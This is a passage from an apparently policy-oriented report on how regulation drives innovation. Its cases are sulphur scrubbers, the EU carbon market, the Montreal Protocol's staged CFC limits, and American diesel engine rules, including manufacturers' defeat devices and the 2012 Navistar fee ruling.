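Early forecasts put the price at $250–350 a ton, but it soon fell to around $100. At that price, the same improvement would be worth $0.8 million. Low-sulphur coal had become much cheaper after Congress deregulated the railways that carried it. In 1995, 55% of the reduction in emissions came from switching fuel and 45% from scrubbers.

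Many economists had expected permits to produce more innovation than direct orders. Taylor and colleagues cite a counterargument from the legal scholar David Driesen. A plant that can cut emissions cheaply has a reason to cut more than its share and sell permits, but a plant with high costs can buy those permits and avoid innovating. Under a uniform limit, both plants need a way to comply.

Legal Planet's *Pollution Markets Haven't Stimulated Innovation* (2012) quotes later research by Taylor, which found that patenting peaked before American permit programmes began and reached its lowest point a few years after trading started. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, attributes part of the fall to lower-than-expected permit prices, which made research look less profitable.

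The fall does not prove that permits discourage invention. The best scrubbers already removed 95% by 1989, so there was less to improve, and cheap coal would have reduced demand for scrubbers under any flexible rule. A fairer conclusion is that firms have little reason to develop new methods when they can meet a cap cheaply with existing ones. Calel notes in *Adopt or Innovate* that earlier permit schemes for several pollutants worked mainly by getting firms to adopt readily available techniques.

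### Lower costs or cleaner exhaust

Patent counts measure how much innovation occurs, but a rule also affects what inventors try to improve. Popp studied both by matching patents to 180 scrubbers at American coal plants. The table counts the scrubbers by the share of sulphur dioxide they removed.

| Federal rule for the plant | Less than 90% | Exactly 90% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (older plants) | 20 | 2 | 11 |
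| 1971 standard | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| 1979 standard | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| 1990 amendments | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Under the 1979 standard, 18 of 41 scrubbers removed exactly the 90% that the rule required of most plants. Of the 16 that removed less, 14 were at plants with low enough emissions to qualify for a 70% requirement. After 1990, 22 of 26 scrubbers removed more than 90%.

To test whether new inventions explained the change, Popp estimated how much patented knowledge was available when each scrubber was installed. Each patent counted for more as people learned about it and then for less as it became outdated. The weight of a patent s years after the patent office granted it was

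e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))

which is 0.22 in the first year, 0.48 after four years and 0.13 after twenty. Popp then compared this stock of knowledge with the scrubbers' performance, allowing for coal prices and other rules.

Four years after its grant, an average patent from before the permit system added 0.0003 percentage points to the share of sulphur dioxide that new scrubbers removed. One from the 1990s added 0.024 points, so a typical year's 66 patents added about 1.6 points. The older patents did reduce a scrubber's running costs, by an average of about $4,100 a year, compared with $6,400 for one from the 1990s. Running costs averaged about $3 million. Popp concluded that inventors worked on making compliance cheaper while the rule fixed the percentage of sulphur dioxide to be removed, and began to make scrubbers cleaner as well when permits rewarded it.

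Taylor and colleagues found that most of the gains in both cost and removal came before 1990, whereas Popp found that the older patents made almost no difference to removal. The two findings are easier to reconcile if better scrubbers already existed but few plants had a reason to buy them. High removal was clearly possible, since a third of the scrubbers at plants too old for the federal standards removed more than 90% of the sulphur. Popp considered this explanation and repeated the calculation on the assumption that patents took about 17 years to have their full effect, but the result was much the same.

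However, the result for the 1990s is based on only 26 scrubbers, and anything else that improved steadily during that decade could look like an effect of the new patents. The 1990 amendments also gave extra permits to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90% of sulphur dioxide, so part of the change may have come from this bonus rather than trading. Later research found that the improvement occurred only in the early years of the permit system.

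The lower costs that Popp credits to the older patents benefited power companies and scrubber makers first, but they could also help regulators, who can require more when a device is cheaper.

Strict rules also ended some lines of research. In the early 1970s patents on cleaning coal before burning it rose quickly, because cleaned coal could help a plant meet the 1971 standard. They collapsed after the 1979 standard, which cleaned coal could not meet. Patents on dry scrubbers also collapsed after 1990. During the 1980s inventors had worked on cheap devices that removed a moderate amount of sulphur, expecting Congress to require them at all old plants. The new law instead created a permit system, and power companies found it cheaper to burn low-sulphur coal at many plants and install powerful wet scrubbers at a few.

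### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules could make a country's firms more competitive by pushing them to innovate. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), separated this claim into three versions:

- The weak version is that regulation leads firms to do more of certain kinds of innovation. The innovation may still cost them more than it earns.
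- The strong version is that firms normally overlook some profitable ideas, and the shock of a new rule makes them look harder. The improvements they find may then more than pay for the cost of complying.
- The narrow version is that only some types of rule, namely performance standards, have this effect.

A technology-forcing standard needs only the weak version to be true. If scrubbers cost power companies more than they save but prevent greater damage to health and forests, the rule can still be worthwhile. The strong version matters more to politicians, who would find it easier to pass strict rules if firms gained more than they spent.

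Jaffe and Palmer studied about two dozen groups of American manufacturing industries between the mid-1970s and 1991. They used each industry's spending on pollution control equipment as a measure of how strict its rules were, and looked at its later research spending and patents, allowing for the industry's size. Industries that spent more on pollution control than others did less research. Within the same industry over time, however, a 10% rise in pollution control spending was followed by a rise of about 1.5% in research spending.

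The reversal came from permanent differences between industries. High-technology industries do a lot of research and produce relatively little pollution, so a simple comparison across industries makes regulation look harmful to innovation. In another setting, the bias could make regulation look helpful instead.

They found no significant effect on patents. This weakens the result, since extra research that produces no extra inventions may be paperwork or adaptation. But they counted all of an industry's patents, so patents on a few new pollution devices would hardly show among thousands of unrelated ones. An earlier study by Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody counted only environmental patents and found that they rose a year or two after compliance costs did. Taylor and colleagues doubt that study too, because its list of patent categories for industrial air pollution missed almost 94% of the sulphur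 patents they had found.

The 1.5% is also an average across very different industries. The estimate was higher for electronic components and timber, and negative for metal products. For radio and television makers, it went from slightly to strongly negative when Jaffe and Palmer measured pollution spending over five years instead of one.

Spending on compliance is a poor measure of strictness. An industry may spend a lot because it has responded badly to an easy rule, while a rule so harsh that it closes plants may lead to little spending. Jaffe and Palmer acknowledge both problems and say they cannot use their data to distinguish the weak version of the Porter hypothesis from the strong one.

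### Similar firms under the European carbon market

In 2005 the European Union started a market in carbon dioxide permits that covered only plants above a certain size. Two companies could therefore be alike in most ways, but only one would be regulated because it owned a plant just over the threshold. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compares such companies, which is much better than comparing whole industries.

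They started with 5,568 regulated companies in 18 countries and matched 3,428 of them with at least one unregulated company in the same country and industry that was similar in age, turnover and patent record. They then compared how each company's low-carbon patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009. The two groups had shown similar patenting trends before 2005, but after that the regulated companies filed more low-carbon patents.

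| | Matched companies | All regulated companies | Simple comparison without matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra low-carbon patents | 84 | 183 | 585 |
| Increase in these companies' low-carbon patents | 36.2% | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Increase in all low-carbon patents at the European Patent Office | 0.38% | 0.83% | 2.6% |

The simple comparison gives more than three times as many extra patents as the matched method does for the same companies. Before the market opened, the companies it would regulate already filed about one in twelve low-carbon patents, although they made up only about one in 5,500 companies. Attributing their whole lead to the market would have confused its effect with differences that already existed between regulated and unregulated companies.

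The 36.2% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.2% to 69.0%. It also comes from companies that do little inventing. The matched companies filed 316 of the 2,189 low-carbon patents that regulated companies filed in 2005–2009. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no match for the companies that filed the other 86% or so, so the middle column depends on the assumption that the largest inventors responded in much the same way as the smaller ones.

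Patents on other technologies rose by 1.9% among the matched companies, so low-carbon research did not displace other research. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also checked 12,000 companies that were likely to supply the regulated ones or buy technology from them, and found no convincing effect in either direction. That differs from the sulphur case, where suppliers did much of the inventing. As with sulphur, though, regulated companies had an easy way to comply. The average permit price was only about €10 a ton, and they made most of their early cuts by running gas-fired power stations ahead of coal-fired ones.

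The European carbon market accounted for about 2% of the surge in European low-carbon patents after 2005. It clearly influenced the companies it covered, but it was too mild, or covered too few important inventors, to have much effect on technology across Europe.

### What patents miss

Most of this evidence, like the car exhaust study by Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, relies on patents. Patents have several weaknesses as evidence, but they are public, dated and sorted by technology, whereas private research budgets for a single pollutant are mostly impossible to obtain.

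Patents vary enormously in value, so the number of patents may rise while useful invention falls. Companies' willingness to patent also changes over time. American companies obtained fewer patents per dollar of research over the decades, and economists disagree about whether ideas became harder to find or companies became less interested in patenting them.

Inventors usually file a patent because they expect to sell something. This makes patents especially hard to interpret in studies of regulation, because when a rule creates a market, a company may patent an idea it has had for years. Some of the jump in sulphur patents after 1970 may therefore reflect old ideas that had become worth protecting.

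Patent offices also sort inventions by technology, not by the inventor's industry. If General Motors designs an electronic controller for fuel injection, official figures may credit the invention to the electronics industry. Patents also miss most of what people learn by running equipment, such as how to stop a scrubber clogging. That learning was a large part of the improvement in this case.

### Cause and effect

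Even with perfect patent data, strictly regulated industries could show more invention because invention leads to regulation. Under American law, better scrubbers made stricter standards for new power stations lawful. From 1987 the EPA also told companies applying for certain permits to use the most stringent control available or explain why they could not, so one company's improvement could become a requirement for the next. Public alarm can also lead to both regulation and invention. In the 1980s, concern about acid rain made new laws more likely and gave researchers a reason to work on the problem.

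Comparing the timing across countries helps somewhat, because patents should rise everywhere at about the same time if general scientific progress is the main cause. In a separate study of pollution controls in several countries, Popp found that inventors responded to their own country's rules and not to foreign ones, even when foreign companies had already done a lot of work on the technology. American inventors did build on earlier foreign patents for nitrogen oxide controls, so a country that regulates late can use knowledge from countries that regulated earlier.

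### Sudden or gradual tightening

None of these studies compares sudden with gradual tightening. The sulphur rules did get stricter in steps, but each step also changed the type of rule, from an emission rate to a percentage cut and then to a market in permits. That makes it impossible to tell how much the size of a step affected patenting. Germany installed scrubbers very quickly once it decided to, but it could buy equipment that American power stations had already spent years making reliable. A fair test would need similar firms that faced the same final limit, some all at once and others in stages.

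The recommendations on pace are therefore judgements rather than measurements. Taylor and colleagues suggest reviewing standards about every five years, with the expectation that they will tighten as technology improves, so that inventors always have a reason to continue. Hart prefers long-term goals that assume costs will fall, with patience in the years between. For regulated firms, the five-year reviews would bring back the ratchet effect. An earlier review of ten American regulations by Nicholas Ashford and colleagues, which Taylor and colleagues cite, complicates both proposals. It concluded that too much uncertainty about future rules may stop innovation, while too little "will stimulate only minimum compliance technology". The cluster of scrubbers at exactly 90% is an example of the second problem.

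## The Montreal Protocol's tightening limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents for cleaning circuit boards. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. By the end of 1992 they had replaced that target with a ban from 1996. The Montreal limits are a much clearer example of a staged commitment than the American sulphur rules, because they kept the same form as they tightened, while the sulphur rules changed type each time.

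The case against CFCs began in 1974, when two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that the gases drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine attacks ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

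### From a freeze to a ban

Countries signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. It limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The table gives the limits for industrial countries as a share of their 1986 levels.

| Where and when parties agreed | Limits on the main CFCs |
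|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, none from 1996 |

The 50% limit planned for 1998 never took effect because the ban on CFCs took effect first. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) calculates that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

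### How the parties revise a limit

Most treaties change only when each country ratifies the change, which can take years. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for substances it already covers. UNEP's *Article 2*, the UN Environment Programme's text of the rule, sets out most of the steps:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available alternatives at least every four years.
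2. Any proposal to change a limit goes to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the formal notice goes out.

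The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) dates the London decision to 29 June 1990 and its entry into force to 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The Copenhagen changes took about ten months to take effect, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

Scheduled reviews led to tighter limits under the Montreal Protocol but not under California's electric car mandate, which shows that reviews alone do not guarantee them. The outcomes differed partly because California's expert panels reported that batteries were not ready, while the Protocol's experts found that ozone depletion was getting worse and substitutes were closer to market.

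The fast procedure can't add a new chemical. That takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

### Exemptions, trade restrictions and money

The ban allows exemptions for essential uses. A country can ask the other parties to allow it a stated quantity of CFCs for a particular use. The use must have no feasible alternative and must be either necessary for health or safety or critical to society. Asthma inhalers were the main example. Unlike California's credits for hybrids, an exemption leaves the ban intact for everyone else. The inhaler exemption also did not stop the search for a replacement, since the most cited patent in Dugoua's collection covers an asthma spray that uses a CFC substitute.

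Parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties in CFCs and products containing them, to keep countries outside the treaty from taking over members' CFC business. They also threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs, which could have included electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. A factory that moved to one of these countries to escape the limits would therefore have lost many customers. Dugoua thinks these restrictions made firms treat the agreement as binding.

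Developing countries objected that they had not caused the problem, since industrial countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. They got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change. Developing countries also wanted access to the new technology. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the industrial countries promised to make access easier but rejected compulsory licensing. The companies that invented substitutes kept control of their patents.

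### DuPont's reversal

The American chemical company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, began looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. Manufacturers dropped such research in about 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. The earlier American ban on CFCs in most spray cans had not produced much research on new chemicals, because companies could replace those sprays with pumps and roll-on deodorants.

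In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFC emissions. DuPont said that neither the market nor government policy had given companies a reason to commercialise the alternatives. It thought that with the right incentives, companies could test the alternatives for toxicity, build factories, redesign equipment and be selling in volume in about five years.

Maxwell and Briscoe explained the change with help from DuPont officials. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In June 1986 DuPont's own scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone. Managers also expected strict American rules if the company did nothing. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the spray can ban, while European companies kept selling,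 so DuPont preferred limits that would bind its rivals too.

Companies that could make substitutes for CFCs also stood to profit. The two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, earned little profit, and their prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Forecasts put the price of the substitutes at five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

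DuPont still resisted a fast phase-out. It wanted 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study, accuses the company of fighting effective controls even after the treaty and quotes a letter from DuPont's chairman to senators dated 4 March 1988. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Within about a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether, but it gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

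A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this, arguing that the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes and knew the panel's findings would bring stricter limits sooner. DuPont's research sped up afterwards. The trade press account *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* (ACHR News) reports that the company's researchers had filed 20 patents on one family of new refrigerants by the end of 1989 and that the first products went on sale in 1991.

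### Patents on substitutes

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and chemists looked for substitutes by replacing chlorine with hydrogen. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 gives HCFC-22, which does less harm to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does almost none. Chemists had known about such molecules for decades, and HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production. For most of the others, companies still had to find a cheap way to make them, test whether they were toxic and adapt equipment to use them.

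Dugoua studied how much of this work followed the treaty by comparing American patents that mentioned 14 possible substitutes with those that mentioned 28 industrial pollutants. The pollutants were unrelated to ozone and had shown similar patent trends before 1987. Before the treaty, each substitute appeared in an average of 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, the average was about 21 patents a year higher than expected from the comparison group, a rise of almost 400%.

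That method counts some patents more than once, because about 40% of them mention more than one substitute. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 chemicals as a single group and compared them with a weighted mix of pollutants whose patent counts had followed the same path before the treaty. On this measure, the treaty led to 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135%. This is probably the better estimate of how much invention increased.

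Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after the Protocol was signed in September 1987. If companies had been hiding old inventions until a market appeared, they would have rushed to file them before their competitors did, causing a spike just after the signing. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start, but most of their patents came after 1989.

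Consumer pressure is another possible cause. Dugoua checked this by looking at six substitutes used only in industrial applications that consumers never see. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply.

The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the scientific news. Patents on substitutes were significantly above the predicted level by 1989, before the London meeting tightened the limits, so the increase did not depend on a formal ban. But by then scientists had linked the ozone hole to CFCs and DuPont had announced that it was leaving the CFC business, so companies might have expected strict national laws even without a treaty. Dugoua's estimate covers the combined effect of the treaty, its revisions and the laws that implemented them.

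Companies that had patented substitutes before the treaty filed 57% of the later patents. The other 43% came from newcomers, which made up 87% of the 566 companies involved.

### Solvent users and the cost of switching

Many electronics firms stopped using CFC-113 to clean circuit boards without waiting for DuPont's planned replacement, which was meant to work in the same equipment. They switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace," one environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe. Their switch undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Small suppliers also saw an opportunity. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes Petroferm, a Florida company whose researchers turned from petroleum work to a new solvent.

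Economists can compare the predicted cost of the phase-out with what happened. As the American government reduced the number of permits to make or import CFCs, their price rose. The price showed roughly what it cost users to give up one more kilogram, since anyone who could switch for less would do so. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared these prices with two official forecasts:

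| Forecast | Compared with actual costs |
|---|---|
| RAND, May 1986 | Much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, slightly too low for CFC-113 |
| EPA, August 1988 | Apparently too low |

The 1986 forecast missed important new products. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, point out that nobody had a commercial way of making HFC-134a in 1986. By 1991 carmakers had begun using it in the air conditioners of most new American cars. The 1988 forecast was too low partly because governments later brought the phase-out forward.

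The case therefore doesn't support a general rule that official forecasts exaggerate costs. Harrington and colleagues also warn that delay may itself lower costs. Companies spent the two years between the forecasts looking intensively for alternatives, and an immediate ban in 1986 might have cost about as much as RAND predicted.

### A modest first target

Economists have predicted that countries will only sign environmental treaties that cost them little, because countries have little reason to pay for clean air that everyone shares. On this view, the Montreal Protocol merely required what most of its members would have done anyway. Dugoua replies that an inexpensive first step can lower the cost of the next.

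Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half of a phase-out is worth 5 to a typical country, and that in 1987 the first half costs 2 and the second 9. A full ban would cost 11 and be worth only 10, so countries refuse it but accept the first half. Companies then do research to comply, which lowers the cost of the second half to 4, so countries accept that too. A government sure that costs would fall this far could have signed the full ban at the start, but the staged treaty let governments act while they still disagreed about the cost.

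Even the first target was arguably technology-forcing, because in 1987 nobody had a ready replacement for CFCs in new refrigerators and car air conditioners. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". Dugoua, who quotes Benedick, notes that he supported this claim only with press articles.

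However, companies could make much of the 50% cut by recycling CFCs and using them more efficiently. European companies could also stop using them in spray cans, as American companies had. DuPont had said it needed about five years to introduce substitutes, and the treaty gave it almost eleven. Dugoua concludes that the target reflected what the industry thought it could manage with enough research. The target was demanding, but much closer to known technology than California's electric-car requirement was.

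The ban agreed in London was arguably more technology-forcing, because it required new chemicals for some kinds of cooling and DuPont did not sell its first HFC products until the following year. Several companies were already working on them by then, so the law was only a few years ahead of the technology.

The Montreal Protocol's history doesn't prove that a modest start produces more innovation than an immediate ban. Negotiators tried to agree on a full ban in 1987 and failed, so nobody can compare the two. The threat of tougher American rules also helped persuade DuPont to support the treaty. Companies may find a staged commitment more attractive when the likely alternative is harsher.

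### Why the conditions were favourable

Fewer than six large companies dominated the CFC business. They expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, so a tighter limit could reward them for their research, which largely removed the ratchet effect. The costs fell on many users, most of whom hardly noticed because CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

The hazard was also measurable. The 1988 scientific panel could report how much ozone had disappeared, and later panels could check whether the limits were strict enough. AI regulators have no comparable measurement.

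Countries signed the treaty while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole, and most of the evidence that settled the argument arrived over the following six months. Luck also helped, since President Reagan, according to Benedick's account, unexpectedly overruled members of his own administration who opposed the agreement.

### HCFCs, HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HCFCs, which were among the first substitutes for CFCs, also contain chlorine and damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. DuPont had planned for HCFCs to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. In 1990 it told Congress that other technologies were not ready for every use and argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes. Congress limited HCFCs anyway. In 1992 the parties to the Protocol added HCFCs to its list of controlled substances, and in 2007 they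 used the fast procedure to bring the phase-out in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030.

HFCs contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a warms the climate less than the CFC-12 it replaced, though far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The companies that developed it were improving what the treaty measured, much as scrubber makers had done under the sulphur rules. The problem was foreseeable. DuPont's 1986 statement had discussed the greenhouse effect of CFCs, and some car industry executives were uneasy about HFC-134a as they adopted it.

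Because the Protocol did not cover HFCs, the parties could not use the fast procedure to limit them. By 2016 they had four competing proposals for an amendment, which UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals* (2016) set side by side. That October they adopted the *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (British edition, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024). Most industrial countries that ratify it must cut their use of HFCs by 10% from 2019 and by 85% from 2036. Most developing countries have later dates.

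The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a staged agreement can correct a poor first solution. Countries already had expert panels, a fund and a regular meeting, so they did not have to create a new treaty. But the correction came 25 years after DuPont began selling HFCs, when they were already in cars and buildings all over the world. Revisions can also discourage innovation. A company that expects the parties to restrict its substitute in ten years may decide not to develop it, even if it would be much better than what people use now. DuPont had an obvious interest in making that argument about HCFCs, but the argument is sound, and it applies to any safeguard that regulators expect to replace.

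## Diesel truck engines: cheating on tests, phased limits and fees for missing them

Governments could check the Montreal Protocol's limits by counting tons of chemicals made and traded. American truck engines had to pass a laboratory test instead, and in the 1990s seven manufacturers sold engines that passed it but polluted much more on the highway. The government responded with earlier deadlines and new tests. It then set limits for 2010 that no existing truck engine could meet, and one company missed them.

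### Clean on the test, dirty on the highway

The official test imitated city driving, with frequent stops and starts. From the mid-1980s, engine makers fitted electronic controls that set when fuel entered the cylinder. Injecting it early saves fuel but makes it burn hotter, which produces more nitrogen oxides. The controls injected fuel late under test conditions, so the engine met the limit, but early during steady highway driving.

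The government called these controls "defeat devices", equipment that makes emission controls less effective in ordinary driving than on the test. According to the EPA, the companies sold 1.3 million engines with these devices, which caused them to emit up to three times as much nitrogen oxide as they should have. NACAA, an association of state and local air regulators, put the excess at more than 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, or about a ton per engine.

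The makers denied breaking the law and claimed that the agency had known about their designs (*"EPA Betrayed Us"*, Transport Topics). *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004), a study partly funded by the engine maker Caterpillar, collected evidence for this claim. In June 1991 Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials that a competitor's engine changed its timing after running for longer than the test lasted. The next month a programmer told the agency that he had worked on Detroit Diesel's defeat software. The EPA maintained that it discovered the problem in 1997. The evidence suggests that the agency was slow to act.

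The makers had a better argument about which engine controls were legal. A control that changes the timing to protect an engine from damage is legal, and it can be hard to distinguish from one that changes it to save fuel. Caterpillar had told the EPA in 1978 that "manufacturers have no choice but to design engines to meet whatever test is prescribed".

### The 1998 settlements

The companies settled on 22 October 1998. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) valued the agreements at more than $1 billion, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, the largest in American environmental enforcement at the time. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998) reported a further $109 million for environmental projects, including research on cleaner engines. The companies expected to spend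 most of the rest on making their engines comply.

The civil penalty came to about $64 an engine, and NACAA called the settlement lenient. The EPA estimated that the controls cut fuel use by 4–8%. A truck that covers 100,000 miles a year at 6 miles a gallon burns about 16,700 gallons, so even a 4% saving is about 670 gallons a year. Truck owners kept that saving, but it helped makers sell engines.

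The other terms were more demanding. The companies had agreed with regulators in 1995 on a limit for 2004 models that would halve nitrogen oxides. They now had to meet it by October 2002, 15 months early. They also had to pass several new tests:

- a European test at 13 combinations of steady speed and load, which better represented highway driving
- a cap of about 1.25 times the normal limit across a wide range of operating conditions
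- from October 2002, a limit on short bursts of pollution, for example when a truck pulls away from traffic lights
- tests of engines already in use

For older engines, the makers had to supply free kits to reduce emissions when a mechanic rebuilt the engine. This requirement worked badly. Morriss and colleagues cite congressional auditors who found in 2004 that only about 12% of the expected number of trucks had received the new software.

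The EPA had strong leverage because engine makers need a new certificate every year to sell their engines. It could not easily have closed the whole industry, but it could refuse a certificate to one company while the others went on selling. A company that fought alone risked losing its customers before a court ruled. In the earlier two-firm model, each firm could safely hold back if the other did, but here no company could count on the others to resist.

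The EPA also held to the new deadline. Cummins had a certified engine by April 2002, which made it hard for others to argue that the limit was impossible to meet. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked a court for more time, which it refused in September. Detroit Diesel complied, while Caterpillar paid more than $54 million in fees over 2002 and 2003 to sell engines that did not comply.

Many truck operators avoided the new engines, which cost $3,000–5,000 more, generally used more fuel and had little track record. In March 2002, orders for new trucks were 170% higher than a year earlier as operators rushed to buy trucks with the old engines. Those trucks could stay in service for ten years or more, which reduced the benefit of the earlier deadline. Makers could not supply prototypes early enough for operators to test them properly, so a longer lead time might have reduced this rush.

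### Limits for 2007 and 2010

In January 2001 the EPA published much stricter limits. The table shows the main steps in grams per horsepower-hour, which is the weight of pollution an engine emits while delivering one horsepower for an hour. The figures up to 1998 come from TransportPolicy.net's guide to American truck standards, *US*.

| Model year | Nitrogen oxides | Particulates (soot) |
|---|---|---|
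| 1988 | 10.7 | 0.60 |
| 1991 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| 1998 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| 2004, brought forward to October 2002 | about 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 2007 | 0.20 for half of sales | 0.01 |
| 2010 | 0.20 for all sales | 0.01 |

The final limit for nitrogen oxides was 95% below the 1998 limit. According to *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Rogers, 2013), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, no technology that existed in 2001 could achieve such a reduction. That is true of truck engines, although power stations had used one of the eventual solutions for decades. Engineers still had to make it small and durable enough for a truck and get it to work at constantly changing speeds.

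Diesel catalysts needed cleaner fuel, as car catalysts had when the EPA required unleaded petrol. Sulphur damages the devices that remove soot and nitrogen oxides, so the EPA regulated the engine and its fuel as a single system. It cut the permitted sulphur in diesel from 500 parts per million to 15, and truck makers had this fuel before they had to sell the new engines. According to MECA, major refiners had to meet the limit for 80% of their highway diesel from June 2006 and for all of it after 2009.

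The soot limit applied to all new engines in 2007, and manufacturers already had a good idea of how to meet it. EPA's *Highway Diesel Progress Review Report 2* (2004) found that they all planned to use a filter with a catalyst, and that some were already selling filters on buses. Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove, so the EPA phased in the limit on them over three years.

### Three ways to cut nitrogen oxides

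Diesel engines run with excess oxygen, so the three-way catalyst used in petrol cars does not work on them. Engineers had three main alternatives.

Exhaust gas recirculation sends some of the exhaust back into the engine. The returned gas contains little oxygen and absorbs heat, so the fuel burns at a lower temperature and less nitrogen oxide forms. But the engine produces more soot and needs more cooling. Most engine makers used this method for the October 2002 deadline.

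An adsorber is a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides on its surface. The engine periodically produces fuel-rich exhaust, which releases the trapped gas and turns it into nitrogen. The EPA's 2004 review reported substantial progress with adsorbers, and one light truck with an adsorber had just gone on sale in limited numbers.

Selective catalytic reduction adds a solution of urea to the exhaust. The heat turns the urea into ammonia, which reacts with nitrogen oxide over a catalyst:

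4NO + 4NH₃ + O₂ → 4N₂ + 6H₂O

The truck needs an extra tank that the driver has to keep filled, but the engine can burn its fuel hot and efficiently because the catalyst cleans the exhaust afterwards. Nearly all makers of heavy truck engines chose this method for 2010.

### Navistar's credits and its fee

Navistar, an American truck and engine maker, tried to meet the 2010 limit with a more advanced form of exhaust gas recirculation. Its engines emitted about 0.50 grams, a large improvement on 4.0 but still two and a half times the limit.

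Navistar could at first keep selling engines that missed the limit because the EPA let makers save up credits from engines that were cleaner than required. In October 2011 Navistar warned the agency that its credits would run out during 2012. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the company expected to have to stop making its heaviest trucks for the American market. The EPA thought the credits might last only three or four months, but Navistar was still using them seven months after its warning. The agency had to act on a forecast from the company that would benefit from relief.

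In January 2012 the EPA issued an interim rule that let manufacturers sell heavy engines emitting up to 0.50 grams if they paid $1,919 per engine. Any manufacturer could pay the fee, but only Navistar needed to. Its competitors, most of which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on selective catalytic reduction, challenged the rule in court.

They won that June. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Brown (2012) wrote for the court that the EPA should have asked for public comment first. The agency had claimed an emergency, but the only one was Navistar's financial trouble, which came from its own choice of technology. Brown also doubted that the fee was high enough to protect the companies that had complied, though the court did not decide that point.

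In September 2012 the EPA issued a final rule with higher fees, and the court struck that down too, on 11 December 2013. The EPA's regulations allowed a fee only if "substantial work will be required" to meet the limit. Most of the industry had already done that work by 2012, so the EPA changed the wording to count past work, without first telling the public it was considering the change. Rogers noted that the agency had never before proposed such a fee after the limit took effect.

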